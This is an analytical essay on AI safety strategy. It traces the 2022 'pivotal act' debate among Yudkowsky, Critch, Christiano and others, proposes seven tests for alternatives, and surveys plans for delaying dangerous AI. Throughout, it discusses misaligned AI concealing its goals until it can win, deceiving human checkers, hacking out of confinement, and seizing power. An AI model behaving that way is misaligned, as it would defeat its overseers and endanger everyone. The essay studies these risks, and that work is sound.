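# From pivotal acts to buying time and defensive acceleration: what replaced the 2022 demand, and whether the replacements hold up

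## What is a pivotal act, and why did the 2022 argument say no weak one exists?

In AI safety, a *pivotal act* is a single deliberate action, usually relying on a powerful AI, that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, in which he argued that humanity needs such an act and that no weak, safe version of one exists. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed other ways to reach the same goal, including slowdowns, treaties, national projects, deterrence and defensive technology. The merit of those proposals depends a good deal on which parts of Yudkowsky's argument are correct.

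*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task a human can do, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). An *intelligence explosion* is very fast progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. It could make the step from AGI to superintelligence short, leaving people little time to notice mistakes.

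*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it could get away with something else. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, opens with two standard reasons why failed alignment could be fatal. The first is that intelligence can in principle serve any goal (*orthogonality*), so a very capable system is not kind by default. The second is that most goals give a system reason to gather resources, improve itself and conceal its aims until it is nearly sure of winning (*instrumental convergence*). An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could kill people without any hostility towards them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods are not on course to deliver even that.

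The purpose of a pivotal act is to end the *acute risk period*, the time when some actor could build an AI that kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

### A guarded term

The definition dates from 2015, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so an AI that seized the universe counted as a pivotal event, and so did one that saved it. Most people who used the word meant only the good kind, and the double sense confused discussions. Destroying the world is probably far easier than saving it, so the question "what is the easiest pivotal act?" had two very different answers. In November 2021 an editor rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's agreement, renaming the disasters "existential catastrophes" and keeping "pivotal act" for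 the good sense only.

Arbital also calls the definition "guarded", meaning that writers should resist stretching it to cover whatever helps a little. In the page's illustration, a dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that goes well, and a black ace for one that goes badly. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is a card that slows the dealing by 1%. Curing cancer also falls outside the definition, because the dealing continues afterwards.

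One of the page's examples is a theorem-proving machine so tightly confined that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs; software checks each proof and then discards it. Such a machine could hardly hurt anyone, but nobody has found a set of theorems that would save the world if we knew they could be proved. In another example, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of work for each day outside. This stops nobody from building a dangerous AI, but it still counts as pivotal under Arbital's definition, because the researchers could work on alignment without hurry while their rivals made almost no progress. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky used the narrower sense, in which the act has to stop others from building a dangerous AI.

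In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this debate took place, complained that people had begun to apply the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter sensibly replied that a delay counts if somebody has a second plan that turns the extra years into lasting safety, or if the delay can continue for as long as necessary. Destroying every chip factory on Earth would meet neither condition, because within a generation firms would rebuild the factories or better algorithms would run on the old chips. If catastrophe is otherwise six months to two years away, ten extra years would still multiply the time for research by five to twenty, but the gain depends on the research succeeding.

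### The argument of 2022

Yudkowsky's list has more than forty points, most of them about the technical difficulty of alignment. He makes the case for a pivotal act mainly in points 4 to 7, 9 and 11, and to a lesser extent in point 3. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Refraining from building AGI only delays it (point 4). GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build something lethal. Yudkowsky's estimate is that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
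2. A weak system does not stop the next builder (point 5). A developer that keeps its own AI harmless leaves everybody else free to build a stronger one. A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky remarks, and owning a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now named Meta, from destroying the world six months later.
3. So the first actors to have AGI must use it for one very large act, while they are still few, that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one (point 6).
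4. An AI strong enough for such an act is not passively safe (points 7 and 9). *Passively safe* means harmless because the system lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky compares an AI that is carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.
5. So alignment has to work on the first critical try (points 3 and 11).

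A *critical* try is one at a level of ability where failure kills everyone. Developers can make any number of attempts on weaker systems first, and Yudkowsky agrees that they will learn from them. But he argues that the lessons may not carry over, and that nobody would survive a failure at the dangerous level to learn from it. His examples of that level include an AI that can design molecular machinery and pay a stranger over the internet to mix the ingredients, and an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

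Point 11 explains why practice would not help much. Machine-learning systems acquire skills through enormous numbers of attempts, but no developer can make a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, let alone a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, since "people will notice". The system would therefore have to apply skills from cheap, safe practice to an expensive, dangerous task, and stay aligned when it did. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* gives a milder version of the problem, in which an AI intelligent enough to invent a cure for cancer might also be intelligent enough to invent a means of extinction, just as humans invented both chemotherapy and nuclear bombs.

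The argument depends on its first claim, that refraining from building AGI only causes delay, and Yudkowsky allows an exception to it. If all the powerful actors refrain in unison, he writes, the time limit still stands, unless progress in computer hardware and in software both come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". Software has to stop as well because better algorithms would otherwise make old chips sufficient. In 2022 he plainly did not expect anyone to meet this very demanding condition, noting that some of the largest laboratories had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety. But such a halt would not require powerful AI. The conclusion that somebody must use an AGI for one enormous act follows only if the halt is unachievable, and that is a political judgement which a theory of machine intelligence does little to settle. Arbital's list of examples similarly classes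 a unified world government with a strong regime for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records how eight members of the team, speaking for themselves and not the company, rated each of Yudkowsky's points. They disagreed about this one. Some thought worldwide cooperation was very unlikely but possible in extreme enough circumstances. One thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to buy time, or even to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's figures of two years and five actors, for which he gave no calculation, matter here because a longer lead would give a smaller group more time.

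### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". An earlier version appears in his dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* dates to November 2021. Issa Rice's wiki page *Pivotal act* quotes it: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Nanosystems are molecular-scale machines, and most of the difficulty is in making sure they are used only for that purpose.

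Yudkowsky meant burning all GPUs as a measure of power, not a plan. He called it a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to keep anyone else from destroying the world. The machines doing the burning would have to move through the open air over the whole planet, find every GPU and damage nothing else, which he considers needlessly hard to align. He also chose the example for a tactical reason. Every pivotal act he knew of was outside what the public would consider, so he picked one he could honestly disown when people took offence. He could disown it only because it overestimates the power needed; if burning all GPUs were the smallest sufficient act, he notes, it would be the correct answer.

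The idea of a pivotal act can be used to test any proposal for making AI safe, by asking whether the proposal would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. According to Yudkowsky, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because the system they make safe cannot do anything so large, or because it can and is then no longer easy to align.

Readers in 2021 doubted that the measure was an overestimate, because ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and chip designers would learn what the machines were looking for and disguise their products. The usual reply was that anyone with an AI that powerful could take further action. A harder problem was that the nearest government might arrest the people in charge and keep the AI for itself. Yudkowsky granted that he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out the act,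 even with alignment solved. The closest he came was a siloed team inside an AI company, or an emergency pact between such a company and the government of Singapore. One reader answered that larger states would be tempted to seize the AI from such a small country.

The yardstick is also based on the assumption that people will resist, since it measures the power needed to stop them if they do. Much less power would be enough if the owners of the chips agreed to switch them off.

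### Why not do it today?

A *weak pivotal act* is a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If one existed, developers could build that AI and use it to end the acute risk period without having solved alignment for powerful AI. Yudkowsky begins his answer to every candidate by asking why people don't do it today if it is so easy. People who can already do it don't need to wait for an AI, while people who can't are asking the AI for something beyond their own abilities and should expect that AI to be dangerous.

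The two halves of this dilemma carry different weights, which a little notation (not Yudkowsky's) makes visible. Let *h* be the most that people can achieve without the AI, *p* the ability that the act requires, and *d* the level at which a misaligned AI becomes dangerous. A weak pivotal act requires

*h* < *p* < *d*.

The question "why not do it today?" shows at most that *p* is greater than *h*. To rule out weak acts, Yudkowsky also needs *p* to be at least as great as *d*. He argues that the opponents have roughly the same abilities as the people trying to stop them, so those people could succeed only with a system that finds plans no human would find. He adds in point 30 that humans could not make such a plan safe by checking it first, because in his view an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than humans in that domain. He also argues in point 8 that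 skills carry over from one task to another, just as any algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky's observation that people have searched for weak acts and found none is poor evidence that none exists. Anyone who found one would have good reason to keep quiet, since the act would probably be illegal or would fail once opponents knew of it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky himself referred to a pivotal act easier than melting GPUs without saying what it was, so by his own account the public list of candidates was incomplete. The search had also involved only a small community for a few years. The conclusion that no weak act exists therefore has to rest on the claim that *p* is at least *d*. Critics tried to refute that claim, for which a single good example would be enough.

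The most developed attempt came from a commenter on the list in 2022, who proposed having a language model with no connection to the outside world write a textbook on AI alignment, of the quality that ten mathematicians as good as Terence Tao might reach in twenty years. Human experts would check it. The model would then be reset, so that it had no memory of the first book, and asked for several more, and the proofs would be compared. The commenter argued this would be safe because humans evolved with much practice at detecting deceit and none at higher mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should overtake people in mathematics long before it could fool them.

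Under the proposal, ability is not a single quantity, so an AI might be far beyond *h* in mathematics and still below *d* in deception. Two of the DeepMind researchers rejected Yudkowsky's point about checking, and one of them said that verification is easier than generation. Another suggested that debate between AI systems, combined with tools for inspecting how they work internally, might produce useful ability from safe training if the method succeeds.

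Other readers made three replies. The first was that an AI clever enough to write the book could probably also hack its way out and model the people checking its work. The second was that a design for an aligned AI has to withstand attack, so its author must be able to think like an attacker, which is close to being able to deceive. The third was that most alignment work is finding the right concepts, and a flawless proof can still be about the wrong thing. I think the third is the most serious, because it ties the proposal back to Arbital's theorem-proving machine.

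That machine's results can be checked perfectly, but nobody knows what to ask it for. A textbook would be far more useful, but experts would have to rely on their own judgment to check much of it. The commenter replied that people can be excellent at the mathematics of security and bad at deception, and that no human liar has ever faced opponents who could reset his memory and question him again. Neither side had evidence about which of these abilities AI systems acquire first. The DeepMind researchers listed a similar question among their own disagreements, which was whether systems become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception.

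Even a sound textbook would not stop the next builder. It would count as pivotal in Arbital's broad sense, like the fifty fast researchers, but its readers would still have to build a powerful AI from its instructions and use it before their rivals caught up. The book would let them make their first critical try with a tested theory.

A narrower candidate is an AI with superhuman skill at designing nanotechnology and at most human skill at everything dangerous. One of the sceptics about the textbook accepted this in principle, but thought developers would have to monitor the system's internal states and shape its learning throughout training. Confining a system without examining it would be nowhere near safe enough. Someone else suggested an AI that persuades everyone to stop. But such an AI is hard to call weak, since a system that could talk the whole world out of building AGI could presumably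 talk its operators into releasing it.

Some of the DeepMind researchers thought that humans could end the acute risk period by cooperating, with modest help from narrow AI and without any system having dangerous capabilities. This approach lowers *p*, because nobody has to overpower owners who agree to stop. It also offers an answer to "why not do it today?" that the dilemma leaves out. People are able to stop today but unwilling, and better evidence, better ways of checking each other or a frightening accident might change their minds. Yudkowsky replies that improving public debate, say by setting a language model loose on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments, would still leave some laboratory or open-source group unpersuaded, and that one such group is enough to cause a catastrophe. His case that no weak act exists is strong when opponents are determined, but much weaker when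 they might change their minds. Paul Christiano also doubted that safety has to come from a single act, as did Andrew Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

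## What was objected to pivotal acts, and what must a replacement do?

Two months before Yudkowsky's list appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to the kind of plan Yudkowsky calls for in it, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Dozens of people had told Critch that the first team to build an aligned AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. Critch counts as force anything that breaks, or threatens to break, property rights or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking into a competitor's computers to destroy its data, sending tiny robots to wreck its hardware without hurting anyone, running machine-written media campaigns to get it closed down by legal means, and making a show of strength followed by an ultimatum.

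### The costs of planning to act alone

Critch mainly argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone has an AGI. A company that plans to shut down all its competitors has to hire people who will at least tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice this and stop cooperating. As the company grows, its staff no longer know each other well, and a newcomer with different opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team does get hold of a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. A rash decision then could cause the catastrophe the team wanted to prevent.

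The effect on rivals may be worse. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies find out. Critch expects them to race harder, because the winner would now take everything, including the right to decide how safety should work. He also expects them to fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. Desperate and frightened companies take more risks. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive has reason to worry, because an employee who would break into other people's property for the greater good might also walk out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the employer.

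Critch has no case on which to test these predictions. He says the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to be planning a pivotal act. But the mechanism he describes only requires rivals to believe that somebody intends one, even if nobody carries it out or is capable of it. The same worry therefore applies to any plan in which one company or country tries to get far enough ahead to control the others.

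A reader of the second post replied that the company's attitude hardly matters. Once it has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI for advice, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad plan or into a good one. The reader thought that rivals can foresee this, so they have no reason to react to what the company believes beforehand. This assumes that alignment succeeds and that rivals expect it to. Companies that doubt each other's alignment methods would have good reason to worry in the years before AGI is built.

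### Many actors instead of one

Critch accepts most of the argument he attacks. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he replaces "the group allows" them to run with "the world allows", and his disagreement depends on that change. Somebody may have to stop the other projects, but it does not follow that the company with the AGI must do it, or must use the AGI to do it. Before it reaches AGI, the company will probably have built other surprising systems. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible, and who can then help bring in regulation.

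Critch would like humanity to develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics without a nuclear explosion. Emergencies would include an AGI that had leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning these weapons. An AGI that prescribed or carried out such an attack might be deceptive, or misaligned in ways its makers did not understand.

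His second post calls the alternative a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions take many separate steps to reach a *pivotal outcome*, a change large enough to put humanity on a safe path. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a process if several states and companies each designed some of the parts and installed them in their own jurisdictions. The process never changes the whole world at once, and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people willing to break the law. Critch considers it safer and more practical than a single act by a single institution, but does not predict that it will succeed.

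Critch also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, and agrees with it. Yudkowsky takes the claim to mean that developers have to align a very powerful system, while Critch takes it as a reason why no single actor should attempt a pivotal act.

### Reducing the risk without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in response to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks that no particular act has to be pivotal, and that aligned AI systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. By free energy he seems to mean easy gains nobody has taken yet, such as profitable work no one is doing or computers no one has secured. If aligned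 systems took these gains first, an unaligned AI built later would have less to grow on, so someone could build one without everyone dying. This is also the hope behind plans for defensive technology.

This view rests on a different picture of how AI develops. Christiano thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people in more ordinary ways. He thinks a system is unlikely to hide its abilities until the last moment, because training selects for systems that do impressive things. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects that it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects people to be able to check the results, since verifying an idea is much easier than producing one in almost every field.

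Christiano's objection about power does not depend on this picture. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning overwhelming hard power, and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly regard it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

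Christiano also compares the odds. Let *a* be the chance that a laboratory manages to align an AI powerful enough for the act, *b* the chance that the act then succeeds, and *q* the chance that ordinary political work restricts dangerous AI in time. (The notation is not his.) A group that has to choose between the two routes should prefer the act only if

*a* × *b* > *q*.

Yudkowsky thinks *a* is very small, so he can prefer the act only if he is extremely confident that *q* is smaller still. Christiano grants that such a policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but rates its chances well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall odds of survival. Critch's argument counts against trying to avoid the choice by pursuing both routes at once, because people who plan to shut down everybody else's projects will find it hard to win governments' trust. One of Critch's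 readers warned that the AI safety community as a whole would lose decision-makers' cooperation if many of its members advocated pivotal acts.

Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and some of his agreements with Yudkowsky count against his own alternative. He accepts that there may be no consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a serious risk every year, and that the world might respond unproductively even then. He thinks refraining from building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that countries have often failed at such problems when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge this large, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. These concessions make it doubtful that a demonstration of the danger would lead to action in time. He also thinks the world could become unrecognisable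 only months after AI starts to have a large impact, which would leave little time for AI-assisted alignment research.

### What the defenders replied

Most defenders of pivotal acts agreed that a company acting alone would be a bad way to save the world, but they doubted that a better one was available. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that people who favour such acts are much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, and are not committing a fallacy. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", the commenter added. This seems right, and it means that much of the disagreement is about politics. Critch's warnings about racing and fear still stand, and the same commenter accepted that advocating aggressive action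 by one party has real downsides.

Yudkowsky replied to the second post by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to submit. He explained that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these measures are. A proposal can easily sound less frightening because its author has left the details vague.

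Other readers of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supplied some of the details. One who had worked on hardware and software systems thought that a non-nuclear pulse still needs an explosive warhead, so that a false alarm would amount to launching a missile. If the emitters were in the United States and the suspected AI in Russia or China, the missile would cross a border. The detectors raise a further difficulty:

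- An imprecise detector that acts readily would shut down computers everywhere.
- An imprecise detector that acts reluctantly would let a rogue AI go unnoticed.
- A precise detector without updates would have to recognise kinds of AI that did not exist when its makers finished it.
- A precise detector with regular updates would give an attacker a way in, through the people who write the updates.

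The same engineer thought that separate machines, tightly restricted messages and human review of each alarm could protect the system quite well against hacking. But he was not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes anything a detector could look for.

These difficulties would affect the immune system whoever built it, so they do not show that one actor would do better than many. Critch had asked his readers to assume that the system would work. But his argument does need an outcome that would be sufficient and that many actors could reach together. Another reader pointed out that after the stereotypical pivotal act, nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, and it is easy to see why that world would be safe. The reader knew of no equally concrete alternative.

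Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of processes but did not want the search limited to them. He wrote that plans with many layers and participants are harder to check for flaws, and that committees can slow a promising project until it fails. He also argued that making one project safer can increase the overall danger. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, delaying a careful AGI project might make that project less dangerous while a careless one overtakes it. Bensinger added that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will prove necessary should want open discussion of such acts.

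### Sudden or gradual

Bensinger had a similar argument in the thread under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon's complaint that people were stretching the term. A critic there wanted to drop the term because he thought it artificially divides possible actions into decisive ones and the rest, and encourages people to think up heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to the next. He granted that a SWAT team storming the control room at Chernobyl in time would have prevented the disaster, but said that most safety comes from other measures. He suggested that market incentives might help make AI safe, because aligned systems may also perform better, though he did not claim that this would be enough.

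Bensinger answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. The critic had challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, but Bensinger thought a lack of precedents proved very little, since AGI would itself be unprecedented. People can't tell from a rule of thumb about complex systems whether a particular case is an exception.

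In the thread under Critch's second post, Bensinger gave a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, processes will be what saves it. His opponent gave the same chance to acts planned as pivotal acts. They had no data that could settle the disagreement, which they traced to how suddenly they expected AGI to arrive. Bensinger regards AGI as an invention that does not work until one day it does, and would then be useful in nearly every field. If the danger arrives that suddenly, only something fast can meet it. The opponent expected intelligent systems to improve more continuously, which would give many smaller measures time to add up.

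Some of the dispute was about what the term means. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, observed that many people take it to mean using AGI to take over the world, although Arbital defines it differently. Raemon granted that safety may not have to come from a single all-or-nothing event, but suggested that people who think so should stop using the term rather than redefine it. He kept the underlying requirement that humanity must somehow get out of the acute risk period. Many plans that sound helpful would not achieve this even if people carried out all of them.

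### Seven tests

Critch and Christiano dispute who should end or greatly reduce the danger, and by what means, but not that something has to do so. Their exchange with Yudkowsky and his defenders yields seven tests for any plan meant to replace the pivotal act.

1. *Reach.* Does the plan stop every actor who could build a lethal AI, including those who refuse to take part? Yudkowsky insists that one remaining laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, and Critch largely agrees. Christiano's point about free energy allows another way to pass, which is to make sure that humanity would survive whatever the remaining builders produce.

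2. *Duration.* Does the effect last until the danger is over, or until a second plan can end it? This follows from Yudkowsky's argument about delay. A commenter on Raemon's post proposed ten years of delay to solve alignment, which he expected to become easier once people know what AGI looks like. He did not think anyone could solve it within the lead of about six months that he credited to OpenAI.

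3. *Safe means.* Does the plan work without a powerful AI of unproven alignment? Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act cannot, and Critch names the same danger among his reasons for keeping AGI out of the enforcement.

4. *Consent.* Have the people, companies and states that the plan binds agreed to it? Critch first wrote of "legitimate" regulation. A reader complained that the word blurs the question of whether something is harmful with the question of whether officials have approved it. Critch accepted this and wrote instead of a broader base of "consensual actors". No plan will have everyone's consent, so the test is a matter of degree.

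5. *Provocation.* When rivals learn of the plan, does it push them to race harder or to strike first? Critch raises this about companies and Christiano about states. The test applies from the day rivals begin to suspect the plan, which may be years before anyone carries it out.

6. *Concentration of power.* Who holds power if the plan succeeds, and what else could they do with it? This is Christiano's objection to the decisive strategic advantage.

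7. *Attainability.* Could people and institutions that actually exist carry out the plan in time? Yudkowsky wrote that all known pivotal acts were outside the *Overton window*, the range of policies the public is willing to consider, and he expected them to stay there. Critch concedes that a pivotal process would involve very hard problems of coordination, and Christiano says much the same about any agreement not to build powerful AI.

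Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, gave the main reply on concentration of power in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he argues, preventing the catastrophe falls to whoever is able to do it. He says such a group should protect the future without locking in its own moral opinions, because it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to lock in theirs. This is a good rule about what the group should want, but Christiano's objection is about what it would be able to do, and everyone else would have to trust it to follow the rule. The test for a replacement is therefore based on abilities and outside checks, with little weight on good intentions.

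Some of the tests conflict. A plan that reaches every actor has to deal with the last one who refuses, and must then give up either some reach or some consent. A commenter on Critch's first post described a similar trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while someone who already ruled the world would need no new technology. Real plans need some of both, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. In the commenter's view, this balance can shift after a shock such as COVID-19, which can change governments' priorities without making them any wiser. People who have prepared in advance then get much further.

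### "Burn all GPUs" under the seven tests

Yudkowsky's example, which he did not advocate carrying out, shows how the tests work. Suppose a company has built an AGI and uses it to release machines that find and melt every GPU on Earth.

The act does well on reach, which is why Yudkowsky chose it. The machines need nobody's cooperation, so it doesn't matter which laboratories are careless or which governments refuse to sign. The doubt about ordinary processors and disguised chips remains.

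Melting the GPUs once would work only for a limited time, because the chip factories would still be standing and could start making replacements. If the machines stayed in the air and melted each new chip as it appeared, the effect could last as long as necessary, and a commenter on Raemon's post counted Yudkowsky's examples among the acts that allow this. But that would mean leaving self-replicating machines in the open for years, under the control of whoever released them.

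The act fails on safe means, as Yudkowsky says himself, because the AI that directs the machines could kill everybody if it is misaligned.

The plan also fails on consent, because neither the owners of the GPUs nor the states where they operate have agreed to it. It could also provoke others. A competitor who learned of it would have a strong reason to finish its own AGI first, and a government might seize the company or attack it. The company could try to keep the plan secret, but that would help only until an employee left and revealed it.

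The conclusion about concentration of power follows from Yudkowsky's own premise that skills carry over from one task to another. If they do, a system able to melt every GPU could presumably destroy much else. The company might intend only to melt GPUs, but no one could hold it to that.

Pivotal acts are not attainable, for both technical and political reasons. Nobody knows how to align an AI that could carry one out, and Yudkowsky could not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to use such an AI.

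So the act passes on reach, passes on duration if the machines keep working, and fails the other five tests. Yudkowsky's sponge, which is perfectly safe and stops nobody, fails on reach and duration but passes the other five, because owning one requires no AI or permission, alarms no rival and confers no power. Counting passes is a poor way to compare plans, because the sponge passes more tests than the act but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A plan that fails on reach or duration leaves the danger in place, however harmless it is, and a plan that fails on safe means could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. How much weight to give consent, provocation and concentration of power depends partly on how likely catastrophe is otherwise, and Yudkowsky and his critics never agreed on that.

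## How does buying time differ from ending the danger?

*Buying time* means postponing dangerous AI without removing the ability to build it. A pivotal act removes the deadline for solving alignment, whereas a delay only postpones it. Most proposals since 2022 would only buy time, and their value depends on what people do with that time.

Let *T* be the number of years until somebody would build a lethal AI if nobody interfered, *L* the length of the delay, and *W* the number of years that researchers need to make such an AI safe. The delay makes the difference only if

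*T* < *W* ≤ *T* + *L*.

If *W* is larger than *T* + *L*, the danger still arrives before the researchers finish. If *W* is no larger than *T*, they would have finished without the delay, which then has drawbacks but no benefit. People who think superintelligence is very far off often believe something like the second case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks they are wrong about the dates but agrees that anyone who holds that view should oppose a slowdown.

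How strictly the upper limit applies depends on whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right. If alignment has to work on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky argues, then research that is nine-tenths finished may not help at all. On Christiano's more gradual picture, each extra year of research lowers the risk somewhat, so even a delay that ends too early does some good.

A delay can also do harm. If the world has far more computing power when the delay ends than when it began, the race that follows may go faster and leave less time to notice mistakes. So for a delay to help, its benefits must also outweigh the harm from a worse race later.

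### How long the safety work might take

Nobody has measured *W*. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed forecasts. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that a few months would not be nearly enough. His main reason is that a misaligned AI could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the fault and repair it. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to superintelligence, and at some of these points developers may have to stop and repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures may also take time.

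Kokotajlo is less sure that a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He finds success plausible within a few years if developers first produce honest AI researchers of about human ability, then run a billion of them at 100 times human speed. His case against three months is stronger than his case for a decade because it requires only a few setbacks. The case for a decade depends on getting reliable work from AI systems before anyone has fully solved alignment, which makes the test of safe means somewhat harder to pass.

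### Two menus of plans

Two widely discussed lists sort plans by how much time political will can provide. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans, the four in its title and a Plan E. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months for alignment, then hands further work to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company, with limited compute and little support from management, rather than on a period of delay. In Plan E there is almost no effort, and the most useful work is building political will.

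Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's estimates, and they don't isolate the effect of time, because Plan A also assumes much more spending on safety. He thinks people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

The other menu is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that its authors offer as a recommendation and not a prediction. They hold that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The scenario has a US president choose among five options in about 2029:

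- *Plan D* ("do nothing" or "default"): companies race as fast as they can, and put AI systems in charge of research and parts of the military for fear that China will do so first.
- *Plan C* ("burn the lead"): the United States regulates AI, but only so far as it can without falling behind China, which means a slowdown of a few months at most.
- *Plan B*: the United States spends its lead in the same way and also sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead longer.
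- *Plan A*: the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
- *Plan S*: governments shut it all down.

The letters do not match exactly, and writers often use them without saying whose list they mean.

| Letter | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation, 10 years | Verified US–China deal, about 10 years |
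| B | US government secures 1–3 years | US spends its lead and sabotages China |
| C | Leading company spends 2–9 months | US spends a few months of its lead |
| D | Small safety team inside a company | Unrestrained race |
| E | Almost no effort | No such option |
| S | No such option | Shutdown |

The two versions of Plan A are similar. But one version of Plan C relies on a company's lead over its competitors and the other on a country's lead over another country, so they could buy different amounts of time even in the same year. Sabotage defines Plan B in *AI 2040*, but Greenblatt's Plan B doesn't require it. The authors also disagree on how safe the best plan is. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if his Plan A goes ahead.

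### Why a longer delay is not always better

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, gives four reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan aims for a delay of about a decade. The most important is that agreements break down. If delay had no drawbacks and could last as long as anyone wanted, the safest choice would be to wait until nobody had any doubts left.

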